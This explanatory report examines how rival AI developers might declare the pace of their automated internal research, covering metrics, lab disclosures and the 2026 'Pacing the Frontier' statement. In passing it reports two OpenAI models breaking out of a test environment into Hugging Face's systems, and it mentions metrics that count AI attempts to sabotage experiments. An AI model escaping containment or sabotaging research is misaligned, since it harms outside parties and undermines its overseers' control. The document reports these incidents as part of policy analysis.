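# Declarations about the pace of internal AI research as a confidence-building measure between rival developers

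## What would rivals declare about their AI research, and why?

A confidence-building measure is a step one rival takes to make another less afraid of it, usually by giving information or acting predictably. Most such steps are voluntary, or bind governments politically but not legally. In the classic Cold War case, the Helsinki Final Act of 1975, European and North American states agreed to give notice of military exercises involving more than 25,000 troops, so that nobody would mistake an exercise for an invasion. Members of the Biological Weapons Convention have had a yearly form for describing their biological research since 1987. Under a similar measure for artificial intelligence, the companies that build the most capable models, or their host states, would declare how fast the companies' research is moving.

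Rival developers would want these declarations because AI has begun to do AI research. "Automated AI research" means using AI systems for any part of this work, from writing code to choosing experiments. If it produces models that are better researchers, those models can help build even better ones, a loop called recursive self-improvement. A company that made progress in this loop before its competitors did might pull far ahead of them, and each company knows that the others could be trying.

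### How a model helps to build its successor

Developers first pretrain a large language model, adjusting it on an enormous quantity of text until it is good at predicting text it has not seen. They then use reinforcement learning, rewarding the model for successful outputs, such as code that runs. A full training run is expensive, so researchers test changes on small models first. A researcher with an idea, such as a cleaner mix of data, writes the code, trains one small model with the change and another without it, and compares the two to decide whether to keep the change. The changes they keep go into the next full run. Anything that shortens this cycle, or lets a lab run more cycles in parallel, helps the lab produce its next model sooner.

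By 2026 the current model was doing much of the work in the research cycle. In July, Alex Cloud of Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, described moving within a year from writing code by hand with Claude's advice to giving Claude high-level instructions and letting it run the experiments. Nicholas Joseph, who leads pretraining at Anthropic, wrote that models were taking over work including infrastructure, code optimization and the design and analysis of experiments, and that this had "significantly increased our rate of progress". Both remarks appear in a collection of staff comments that the GitHub user akrolsmir (2026) saved as *Pacing the Frontier*. The remarks are first-hand but include no numbers, and Cloud and Joseph had just signed a statement warning of acceleration.

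In June Anthropic disclosed that Claude wrote more than 80% of its internal code, as Axios reported in *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. That figure measures how much of the work AI does, but rivals worry about the pace of research, meaning how fast a developer's research improves what its models can do. A lab could have AI write nearly all of its code and still be slowed by a shortage of chips or good ideas.

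Outsiders see little of this, because much of it depends on internal deployment, the use of a model inside the company that built it, before or without release. On August 1 OpenAI announced that an internal version of its Astra model had produced advances on ten major open problems in mathematics, according to Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026). Customers got the model about a month later. During that month, and for however long they had it before the announcement, OpenAI's researchers could use a model that competitors could not test.

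Developers never release some of their models. In July, two OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI later said that one was a research prototype it had never meant to release. Nolan (2026) reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that Hugging Face had detected and contained the intrusion days before OpenAI connected it with its own testing. Outsiders learned of the prototype because it did damage. A competitor who judges OpenAI by its product launches is relying on old evidence and cannot tell how old it is. The detection lag is the time between a rival changing its behaviour and others learning of it.

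### Declaration, verification, limit, pause

A declaration is a statement that a developer or a state makes about its own activities, in an agreed form, to rivals, a third party or the public. Lab A might report that its strongest internal model is four months ahead of its strongest released one, and that AI agents launched two thirds of last quarter's experiments. Verification means checking that report against evidence that Lab A does not control, such as a utility's record of the power its data centres draw. Public argument about slowing AI tends to conflate these measures with slowing down, but Lab A can make a declaration and have it verified without changing its research.

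An agreed limit restricts what Lab A may do, because the parties promise to stay under a ceiling or a rate of progress. The lead lawmakers behind three state AI safety laws called for something of this kind in September 2026, in a statement on the New York State Assembly website (2026) that urged the labs to set up a "Mutually Agreed Pacing Framework". A pause is a halt to some activity. A company can call one by itself, without an agreement or outside checks, as OpenAI did with part of its model development after the Hugging Face breach. "Pacing", which became the slogan of 2026, covers both limits and pauses, and means deliberately limiting the speed of frontier development, alone or together with rivals. A company could endorse pacing without declaring anything about its research, and one that declared everything could still refuse to slow down.

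### False alarm and false reassurance

A useful declaration would reduce two opposite errors. Suppose labs A and B each plan ten weeks of safety testing before their next releases.

The first case is a false alarm. Suppose B's research is moving at its usual speed, but A hears rumours of a breakthrough, sees B hiring, and concludes that B has doubled its pace. A cuts its testing to three weeks and releases early. B doesn't know about the rumours and sees only that A has sped up, so it cuts its own testing too. A takes this as confirmation of its fear, and both labs are now racing although neither intended to.

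Now suppose that B really has doubled its pace, but keeps its new models internal and goes on releasing modest products on the old schedule. A is falsely reassured and keeps to its ten weeks until B releases a model far ahead of anything A has. A then panics and tries to close the whole gap at once, cutting testing first. B has meanwhile learned that it can accelerate unseen. A will no longer assume that a quiet rival is a slow one, so a single case of false reassurance makes later false alarms more likely.

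A may do better to skimp on its tests even if it thinks B probably hasn't accelerated. Let *c* be the harm to A from skimping, *L* the larger loss to A if B has accelerated and A has not responded, and *p* the probability A gives to B's having accelerated. If skimping would avert the loss, A does better to skimp whenever *p* × *L* is greater than *c*. When *L* is ten times *c*, the threshold for *p* is 10%. A needs evidence from B that is strong enough to push *p* below the threshold when B is going slowly, but that leaves *p* high when B is not.

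This works only if A would rather go slowly when B does. Axios described the labs' position as a prisoner's dilemma. In the strict form of that game, each player does better by racing whatever the other does, so even perfect information about the rival would change nothing. In TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for ‘Pacing The Frontier’* (2026), John Strand, the owner of a security firm, described a different game, in which slowing down works only if each side believes the other will too. Game theorists call this an assurance game, and in it credible information can be enough to lead both players to slow down. It is unclear which game the labs are in, and the answer may differ between companies and states. Many of the lab employees quoted below talk as if they would slow down if their rivals did. President Trump's remark in September that "whoever wins AI, wins" fits the prisoner's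 dilemma better.

### Four audiences

What a declaration should include depends on who will read it. A rival company wants to know whether it is falling behind, but it would equally like to learn the other lab's methods, so the declaring lab has a reason to keep its figures coarse. A rival state looks for military consequences, expects some deceit, and can compare the declaration with intelligence from its own satellites and spies.

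A developer's own government can compel answers and keep them secret, so it can ask for far more detail. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (2025) recommended that developers rapidly disclose potentially catastrophic risks to their home governments once AI agents significantly automate or speed up AI development. Home governments already get early word informally. For example, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, previewed the unreleased Astra in Washington meetings in late July, Axios reported.

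The public is least able to use technical figures, but the case for including the public is political. Jason Wolfe of OpenAI wrote that democratic decisions about the pace of AI are impossible without information on training, internal deployment and the speed of progress. An anonymous Anthropic employee complained that many politicians still dismiss AI's capabilities as marketing, while people inside the companies argue over whether AI will improve itself beyond control in two years or four.

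The same declaration can also reassure one audience and alarm another. An American lab that tells Washington it is well ahead of China gives Beijing a reason to speed up.

### Earlier proposals

The idea of confidence-building measures for AI is older than the worry about automated research. In *AI and International Stability* (2021), Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre feared that military AI could cause accidents and escalation, for example if an autonomous vessel did something its commanders had not intended. They suggested an agreement on such incidents, modelled on the 1972 agreement between the American and Soviet navies on encounters at sea. In January 2023 OpenAI and the Berkeley Risk and Security Lab held a workshop on foundation models, the large general-purpose models that developers adapt to many tasks. The proceedings covered crisis hotlines, sharing incident reports, published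 descriptions of models, watermarks, joint testing exercises and shared datasets. Neither set of proposals centred on how fast a lab was improving its own models, and in early 2023 models did little of that work themselves.

### The statement of July 2026

The question became pressing over a few months. In April Anthropic revealed that an unreleased model, Claude Mythos, had found security flaws that had gone undetected in widely used software for nearly two decades. In June the company called for a globally coordinated way to pause. OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach on July 21. A week later employees of the leading companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They wrote that the companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, that capabilities might then advance faster than anyone's ability to understand or control them, and that competition keeps any company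 or country from slowing down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools "to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". Stan (2026) noted in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* that they did not ask anybody to slow down yet.

The first day's list had 1,134 names, 267 of them anonymous, and Simon Willison later counted 1,324. Senior leaders signed, including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, and the chief strategy officer of Google DeepMind. Nearly half of the early signatures came from Anthropic. A tally reproduced in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace* put the early signatories at roughly 10% of Anthropic's staff, 3% of OpenAI's and 2% of Google DeepMind's. Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the statement as companies. Meta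 declined to comment and Google had not replied when CNN asked, according to ABC7 Los Angeles' *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026).

The Decoder pointed out in *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* that not everyone who signed fully agreed. Danny Sawyer of Google thought deliberate pacing would be extremely difficult and might do more harm than good, but signed because a plan made in advance would be better than one made in a crisis. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI did not know what form the tools should take, or whether automated research was the right thing to single out. Lauren Deason of Meta wanted much more clarity about what being able to pace research would mean.

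Brandon Houghton of OpenAI warned that rules covering only public models could push the most advanced capabilities into private systems, beyond independent scrutiny. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, valued the statement for creating common knowledge, which means that everyone knows something and knows that the others know it too. He wanted the labs to start designing mechanisms voluntarily, before the government got involved. Some labs have since published curves of their training progress or announced their own pauses.

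Critics responded within hours. The most common complaint in The AI Daily Brief's roundup, *The AI Industry Asks Government to Slow It Down* (2026), was that the signatories wanted the government to stop work they could stop themselves. David Sacks, formerly President Trump's AI czar, made the same argument in September, telling the labs to slow down and ask for nothing in return, as Constantin (2026) reported in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*. The signatories reply that a lab that slows down alone loses its lead to a less careful developer. That is a fair argument about slowing down, but it is weaker for declarations, because a lab can publish a good deal about its pace without giving up its lead.

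Another complaint was regulatory capture, in which an industry shapes regulation to its own advantage. Adam Thierer, a policy analyst, called it outrageous that the two leading American labs should seek constraints on the whole sector. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, noted that Anthropic was winning the race it proposed to slow and was preparing to sell shares to the public. Some signatories shared the worry, and Joseph Krisciunas of OpenAI called his own endorsement conflicted for this reason. A duty to report shuts out newcomers less than a limit on progress would, but whoever designs the reporting form can still tailor it to the leaders' strengths. Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, instead found the text too soft and wanted it to mention stopping.

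Critics asked why China would wait if American labs paced themselves, and this charge of naivety has proved the hardest to answer. Dean Ball of OpenAI replied that an arrangement could begin with just the United States and China, but neither government has shown much interest. Garekar (2026) reported in *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* that Trump refused any slowdown in September, saying the United States was ahead and should stay there, and that he and his allies dismissed the labs' concerns as overblown or self-serving. According to TechRadar, Beijing responded to the American executives by accusing them of "fearmongering" from a Cold War playbook. A declaration asks less of both governments than a slowdown would, because a state can describe its research without slowing it. But a government that sees the whole subject as an opponent's tactic will see the opponent's declarations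 that way too.

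## Which measurements show how fast automated research is moving?

Suppose Lab A wants to know whether Lab B's models are improving faster than before. Lab B could report its research inputs, such as chips and staff, its research activity, such as how much of the code AI writes, or its results, meaning how much better its models have become. Only results measure research pace directly, but they come last and are the hardest to interpret, so most proposals also ask for inputs and activity.

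*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026), by Chan, Padarath and colleagues, has the fullest list of metrics. Four of its fourteen concern only how well people oversee AIs that do research, for instance how often an AI has tried to sabotage an experiment. The table gives the other ten, with the paper's ratings of how sensitive each would be for a company to share. In the table, "compute" means processing power.

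| Kind | What the lab reports | Sign of automation or speed | What it misses | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input | Compute split between training, experiments, internal AI agents and customers | Internal agents use a growing share | Efficiency gains and customer demand also move the split | High |
| Input | Number of researchers and the spread of their performance | Headcount falls, or the spread widens | Funding and hiring markets; headcount may rise until automation is nearly complete | Moderate to high |
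| Input | Compute as a share of research spending | Share rises | Bigger training runs, dearer chips, waste | Moderate |
| Activity | How researchers spend their time | Less coding, more directing and reviewing AI | Changed priorities; thinking away from the screen | Low to moderate |
| Activity | Staff estimates of their own speed-up | Estimates rise | Novelty inflates them, habit deflates them | Low |
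| Activity | AI's part in major decisions | Staff adopt AI recommendations unchanged | Whether the decisions are good | High |
| Activity | Actions AI may take without approval | List grows | Practice can differ from the written rule | Moderate to high |
| Result | Scores on AI research tasks | Scores rise | Real research is messier; tests leak into training data and top out | Low |
| Result | AI alone against people and mixed teams | AI alone pulls ahead | Depends on the people and the tasks | Low to moderate |
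| Result | Compute needed for a fixed score | Falls faster each year | Cause of the gain; the best score attainable | Low to moderate |

### What inputs and activity leave out

The most useful input for a rival would be the split of a lab's compute between internal work and customers. AI agents need chips to run on, so the internal share should rise as a lab automates its research. If the business were merely growing, both uses would rise. But the split doesn't show whether the agents' work is any good, and two labs may label the same job differently.

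Compute's share of spending is simpler to calculate but easier to misread, because it can rise without AI doing any more of the work. A lab that spends $8 billion on research compute and $2 billion on everything else has a share of 80%. If it doubles its compute spending for a bigger training run, the share rises to 89%.

Activity figures, such as Anthropic's figure for code written by Claude or the number of tasks that staff hand over to agents, measure the research more directly. A record of researchers' time would show how long people spend checking what AI has written, which a count of code misses. But collecting it would mean installing software that classifies whatever is on their screens.

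Surveying staff is the easiest method. However, when METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, reviewed a risk report that Anthropic published in February, it thought the report's staff survey provided little evidence about overall risk. METR objected to the sample size, the framing and the coarseness of the questions, and its earlier research had shown how hard it is to get calibrated answers to surveys like this.

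### Who would see the figures

The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank also known as IFP, drew up a broader list in August 2026. It wants companies to disclose five kinds of information:

- general capabilities and the science of AI, including how internal models do on long or messy tasks and how much pretraining, reinforcement learning and better data each contribute to progress;
- capabilities for AI research in particular, from engineering to generating ideas and managing a research team;
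- the company's own automation, including how often people review AI's work, how compute divides between experiments designed by AI and by people, how far internal models are ahead of public ones, and how fast the models are improving;
- risk management practices, and incidents arising from automated research;
- the documents that set out how a model should behave.

The figures on a company's own automation would help a rival most. Last summer, competitors could not see how far OpenAI's internal Astra was ahead of its products, but they could have learned this from one of these figures.

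The two lists are meant for different readers. Chan and colleagues suggest that governments set up confidential reporting, possibly publishing only industry-wide aggregates, for four metrics: the compute split, compute's share of spending, AI's part in major decisions, and incidents in which AI subverts research. IFP generally prefers public disclosure, and its list includes each company's compute breakdown. It argues that most frontier labs in the United States and China probably already understand the industry-level science, and that the public interest in company-level figures outweighs commercial secrecy. It makes an exception for some cutting-edge breakthroughs. However, IFP opposes a legal duty to publish the technical figures and would reserve mandates for risk management, incidents, whistleblower protection and model-behaviour documents. A rival would learn little about pace from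 these mandatory disclosures.

Industry-wide averages would protect secrets, but they are a poor fit for a confidence-building measure. A developer wants to know whether a particular rival has sped up, and an average across ten companies won't show that. If the average covered only two companies, each could work out the other's figure from its own.

### From automated share to speed

Suppose B declares that AI does 80% of its research. B may still be moving much less than ten times faster, because the work left to people sets a limit. Take a project that used to take 100 days. AI takes over 80 days' worth of the work and does it ten times faster, in 8 days. People still need 20 days for the rest. The project now takes 28 days, so the pace has risen about 3.6 times. In general, if AI does a share *p* of the work *s* times faster, the pace rises by a factor of

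1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*)

Even an infinitely fast AI would leave the 20 days of human work, so when *p* is 0.8 the pace can rise at most fivefold. Computer scientists call the formula Amdahl's law and use it to calculate how much faster a program runs when one part of it is sped up.

Here *p* is the share of the original working time that AI speeds up, which differs from the share of code that AI writes. If coding took up 40% of researchers' time and AI now does 80% of the coding, *p* is 0.32. If AI does that work ten times faster, research moves 1.4 times as fast overall. Thomas Kwa of METR made a related argument about Anthropic's growing code output. He argued that if work other than coding is a strict bottleneck, faster coding can raise even the lab's total output of code only up to a limit. He added that others at METR disagree.

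The last few percent of automation can speed up research more than all the automation before it. If AI works 100 times faster than humans, automating half the work makes research about twice as fast, automating 95% makes it about 17 times as fast, and automating all of it makes it 100 times as fast. Chan and colleagues warned that a lab might automate nearly everything and still be waiting on one human task, such as setting the direction of research. When AI takes over that task, progress could jump while the declared share of automated work barely changes.

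Chips are another bottleneck. Suppose that 50 of the original 100 days were spent waiting for experiments to run, and that AI does 80% of the remaining work ten times faster. The project then takes 50 days of waiting, 10 of human work and 4 of AI work, for a total of 64 days and a speed-up of only 1.6 times. Automating all the human work could at most double the pace. To go faster than that, the lab must buy more chips or learn more from each hour of chip time.

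The formula assumes that the mix of work is fixed, that its steps happen one after another, and that AI's work is at least as good as the work it replaces. In practice, people save time by planning the next experiment while agents code the last one, but they also spend time checking what the agents did. When code takes less effort to write, researchers are also more likely to try ideas that weren't worth coding before, many of which will fail. The formula also holds *p* and *s* constant, whereas in recursive self-improvement each new model would raise both. If good ideas get harder to find, faster research may not bring proportionally faster progress.

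### The length of task a model can finish

METR's time horizon is the best-known measure of results. It is the length of task, measured by the time a human expert needs, that a model has a 50% chance of completing. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes a test of more than a hundred tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. For most of them, METR pays professionals to attempt the task and averages the times of those who succeed. A model tries each task six times. METR then fits a curve of the model's success rate against task length and finds the length at which the curve crosses 50%.

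GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. This does not mean it could work alone for that long, or do any job that takes a person two hours. The tasks are self-contained and a computer can mark them. The professionals also start without knowing the project, as a new hire would, so someone who knew it would probably be quicker.

By early 2026, METR's test had few tasks long enough to challenge the best models. METR estimated a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours, as METR's Ajeya Cotra noted in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026). In November, METR added much longer tasks, described in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take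 a person about a working week, and that the horizon is doubling every 3.6 months. From 2019 through 2025 it doubled a little less than twice a year, so growth has accelerated markedly, even allowing for the change of tasks.

This acceleration was measured on work that a computer can grade. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR also asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the designs useful. Horizons measured on real work are also far shorter. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares extrapolations of METR's results with the task lengths that OpenAI and Google report from work inside the companies. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated lengths were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. B could therefore declare a much longer or shorter horizon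 depending on whose tasks it used.

METR's regular measurements cover public models, so they don't show A what B is using internally. B could fill this gap by having its strongest internal model tested the same way.

### Choosing experiments

If chips are the bottleneck, much depends on whether AI can choose good experiments. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tests this skill separately from coding. The model under test proposes experiments and interprets the results, while a second AI agent, the same in every run, writes the code. In each run, the model has 40 hours of computing on one Nvidia H100 chip to get the best score it can on one of eight research problems, such as selecting pretraining data. Twenty-four human experts, at least two per problem, worked with the same coding agent and the same budget, and the best human attempt on each problem became the baseline. A model that matches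 the expert's 40-hour result in 20 chip-hours has a "compute multiplier" of 2.

Of the 20 models tested, Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest multiplier, 2.3 (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37), at about a thirtieth of the experts' cost. If that multiplier applied to the 100-day project above, the 50 days of waiting would shrink to 22, and the overall speed-up would rise from 1.6 to 2.8. It may not apply, because frontier labs run many experiments at once on far more than one chip.

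The best models' multiplier has doubled about every 3 months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that. Their final scores in the same runs have doubled every 14.6 months throughout. The models now reach a given result much sooner, but their final results aren't improving any faster than before. B could honestly declare either doubling time, and A would draw opposite conclusions from the two.

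A single multiplier doesn't show some of the models' weaknesses. In the transcripts that Jaffe and Sherburn reviewed, the strongest experts first measured how much their results varied by chance, and then ignored any gain smaller than that. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check whether a gain was real. When Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the scoring rule on four of the problems, the multipliers of the two models they tried fell by roughly half, although with so few problems that could be chance. Neither the 540 model submissions they labelled nor the experts' submissions contained a component new to the research literature.

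TasteVal gives the model a problem, but a research leader has to find one. In *IdeaTaste*, Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026) had six models write more than 90,000 research proposals from the literature available in 2025, then compared the proposals with what researchers published in 2026. The proposals matched the broad directions of the published work but fell far short on concrete approaches. The test penalises good ideas that no human happened to have. Still, together with METR's unusable evaluation designs, the result suggests that choosing what to work on was still largely a human job in late 2026. In the formula, that is the kind of task that holds back all the others.

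### Do capability indices show acceleration?

An index that combines many benchmarks, or standard tests, should depend less on the quirks of any one. The main independent one is the Epoch Capabilities Index, maintained by the research group Epoch AI. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) found strong evidence of acceleration in the index, in METR's time horizon and in a set of mathematics benchmarks. It found none in a fourth measure, based on machine-learning puzzles that models had only five attempts to solve, without outside tools. Reasoning models, which work through a problem in text before answering, were improving two to three times as fast as other models. Because reasoning models arrived in 2024, the finding is better evidence that a new training method worked than that AI was speeding up research.

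The evidence from 2026 is mixed. IFP noted in August that Anthropic's own benchmarking put its Mythos models on a steeper trend, while Epoch's showed no recent speed-up. METR then spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, and its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on internal data, much of which Anthropic redacted from the published version. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch index were rising 1.9 times as fast as before October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

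*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reported that other ways of analysing the benchmarks gave results from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including other developers' models lowered the figure to 1.4. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration, and tentatively attributed about 80% of it to AI. This is the best estimate anyone outside a lab has produced, but it covers only one company and mostly tasks with clear answers. In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch's own work. None of them, including the two at the top of Epoch's index, met the standard Epoch sets for an employee.

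Gregory Lewis doubts that statements like "twice as fast" mean much. He argues in *General capability* (2026) that they require a scale on which each point stands for the same amount of improvement, as each degree Celsius does for temperature, and that AI has no such scale. A higher score may show that one model is better than another without showing by how much. The objection is weaker for measures with natural units, such as hours of human work. Even then, a time horizon that doubles every four months looks steady on a logarithmic chart and accelerating on a linear one. Declaring doubling times would avoid that ambiguity, because a shortening doubling time means acceleration on both charts.

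Training efficiency also has natural units. If a lab needs half as much compute as last year to reach a fixed score, its efficiency has doubled. But the measured gain depends on the size of the model the lab tests. Chan and colleagues cite a comparison in which the transformer, the design behind today's language models, was 6.3 times as efficient as an older design at a small scale and 26 times as efficient with thirty times the compute. Pretraining loss is easier to compare over time but doesn't capture what reinforcement learning adds. Counting discoveries is a worse measure because they come in bursts and vary enormously in importance. OpenAI's mathematical results in August showed that it had a strong model, but not how quickly it was building the next one.

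### No agreed danger line

Even if B accurately declared a speed-up of 2.4, there would be no agreement on whether that was dangerous. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) found in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* that Anthropic and OpenAI had published figures on productivity and AI use without proposing values at which those figures would trigger limits. They also cited a survey of 25 AI researchers in which respondents doubted that anyone could define effective red lines. One said that "the more concrete your red line, the more decoupled it becomes" from the underlying risk.

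Companies have their own thresholds for automated research. OpenAI's "High" level for self-improvement, quoted by Chan and colleagues, applies when a model is as useful as giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant. Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that Anthropic would reach its numerical threshold when overall progress is twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and the increase is plausibly due to AI. Labs are hard to compare when each uses its own past as the baseline. Two labs moving at the same speed today could be on opposite sides of the threshold because one of them used to be slower.

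Even a numerical threshold leaves room for dispute. In August Anthropic said publicly that AI was not yet speeding up its research by a factor of 2. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR used the private version of the same report to calculate that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97. In November Anthropic told prospective shareholders that it "may imminently meet" its threshold, while Cotra, who had not worked on METR's assessment, thought it had already met it. The indicator's confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8 is consistent with either view. IFP wants government and industry to work out thresholds in advance, but has not proposed a number.

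## What have AI companies disclosed so far?

Anthropic's June 2026 figure for code written by Claude showed rivals that the company had changed how it worked, but not how fast its models were improving. OpenAI published a fuller account of its own automation in September. In November and December, both companies released a measure of results, the pretraining loss of their models since 2022 or 2023, including some that customers could not use.

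### OpenAI's "research intern"

On September 6, OpenAI announced that it had an automated research intern, a goal it had set the previous autumn. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) defines the intern as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. In September, people still set the priorities and judged which results to pursue. OpenAI's next goal is an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

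Pogorelec (2026), in *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*, summarised the measurements released with the announcement. By mid-August, the median researcher who used coding agents was using more than $600 worth of AI a day at OpenAI's customer prices, and the researcher at the 90th percentile was using more than $7,000 worth. Agents put in 3.1 working days for every eight hours that people worked, whereas in June they had still put in less than people did. The number of experiments per active experimenter was also the highest since OpenAI began counting in January 2025, although available compute had grown over the same period.

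The 3.1 measures the agents' effort, some of which may go into code that nobody keeps. It doesn't give *p* or *s* in the formula above, so a competitor can't read it as a speed-up. OpenAI wrote that the overall pace of progress would probably lag behind these measures, because research has many possible bottlenecks. A competitor can still infer that use of agents inside OpenAI grew very quickly over one summer, and that the company was willing to pay for it.

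In November OpenAI added success rates. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that agents finished 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without human help. They did well at checking on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks involving inference (running a trained model). These rates are more useful to a rival than the spending figures because they suggest where OpenAI still depends on people. They also suggest slower progress than public benchmarks do. Naam found that the length of real tasks OpenAI's agents could finish 80% of the time grew much more slowly between June and October than extrapolations of METR's horizon implied. A rival would still need to know how OpenAI picked the tasks and what it counted as help.

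### How pretraining loss works

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at each point it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) uses the example "I really like chocolate". The tester gives the model the first three words and looks up the probability it assigned to "chocolate". The tester does the same for each token in a long text, then averages the negative natural logarithms of these probabilities to get the loss, or log-perplexity.

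Suppose a text has only three tokens to predict, and the model gave the correct ones probabilities of 50%, 25% and 80%. The negative logarithms are 0.69, 1.39 and 0.22, and the loss is their average, 0.77. A model that was certain and right every time would score 0. Raising *e* to the power of the loss gives the perplexity, here 2.15. This means that, on average, the model was as uncertain as if it had been choosing between 2.15 equally likely tokens.

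The model must not have trained on the test text, or it could score well from memory. OpenAI has tracked the measure privately since at least 2019, and from GPT-3.5 on it has tested models on internal code that it keeps out of their training data, according to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026). Private code works well for this because copies of it are unlikely to appear on the web, but nobody else can repeat the test.

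### OpenAI's curve

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published the company's record on November 22 in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026). He acknowledged that this would show competitors more clearly where OpenAI stood, but judged that the need for shared safety measures outweighed that concern. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) lists three values from the record: about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4, and 0.76 for the model that began producing major results in mathematics.

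GPT-3.5 has a perplexity of 2.69 on the code, and the later mathematical model has a perplexity of 2.14. This difference compounds over longer text. If both models split the code into the same tokens, the mathematical model would give a typical stretch of ten tokens about ten times the probability that GPT-3.5 gave it.

Most of the fall in loss is recent. Zvi Mowshowitz pointed out in Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) that pretraining had barely improved between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. Models improved during those years mainly through reinforcement learning and other training after pretraining. The loss then dropped steeply, starting with GPT-5.3. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese account of both companies' figures, reports that GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, scored 0.761 and that an unreleased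 model from the same month had already reached 0.732.

METR's *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fits two straight lines to the data, leaving out the unreleased model. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. The second slope is uncertain because it is based on less than a year of models, and 机器之心 gives METR's range for the speedup as roughly 4 to 10 times.

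A rival would probably extrapolate the trend in loss. Pachocki expects "further transformative capabilities" at a loss of 0.68 to 0.70, but doesn't know what they will be. OpenAI's loss was 0.732 in November and would reach 0.70 about two and a half months later at the new rate, or about 17 months later at the old one.

### Why the loss fell faster

Some of the acceleration could come from how it was measured. The philosopher Toby Ord suspected that the shape of the curve was an artefact, and OpenAI concedes that its set of held-out code is small. Mowshowitz doubted Ord's explanation but thought it possible. He also noted a concern that OpenAI had not corrected for a change in how its models split text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o.

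If the acceleration is real, AI may not have caused it. In *gw's Shortform*, a thread on the forum LessWrong, gw (2026) offered an explanation that doesn't require automated research. OpenAI had failed for two years to scale up its pretraining. Around March 2026, just when METR's line bends, it finished a model that its president, Greg Brockman, described as two years of research coming to fruition at once. On this account, OpenAI solved its pretraining problems, applied two years of ordinary human ideas together, and then used compute that was already available for them. gw did not claim to know this was true, but called it the null hypothesis to beat.

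There is a similar explanation for Anthropic's progress, which METR found had roughly doubled in speed, mostly because of AI. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread begun in 2024, the blogger nostalgebraist observed that OpenAI's models had also begun improving about twice as fast in 2024, when reinforcement learning for reasoning arrived and coding agents were still too weak to be the cause. Anthropic's models showed no such jump until late 2025, so perhaps Anthropic was getting the same benefit from reinforcement learning a year later.

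A rival needs to know which explanation is right, because a lab that has caught up after a delay will probably slow down again, while one whose models are speeding up their own development may not. The published losses aren't enough to tell yet. More data points in 2027 would help, as would plotting the same losses against training compute, which Raschka has requested, to separate the effect of larger training runs from that of better methods.

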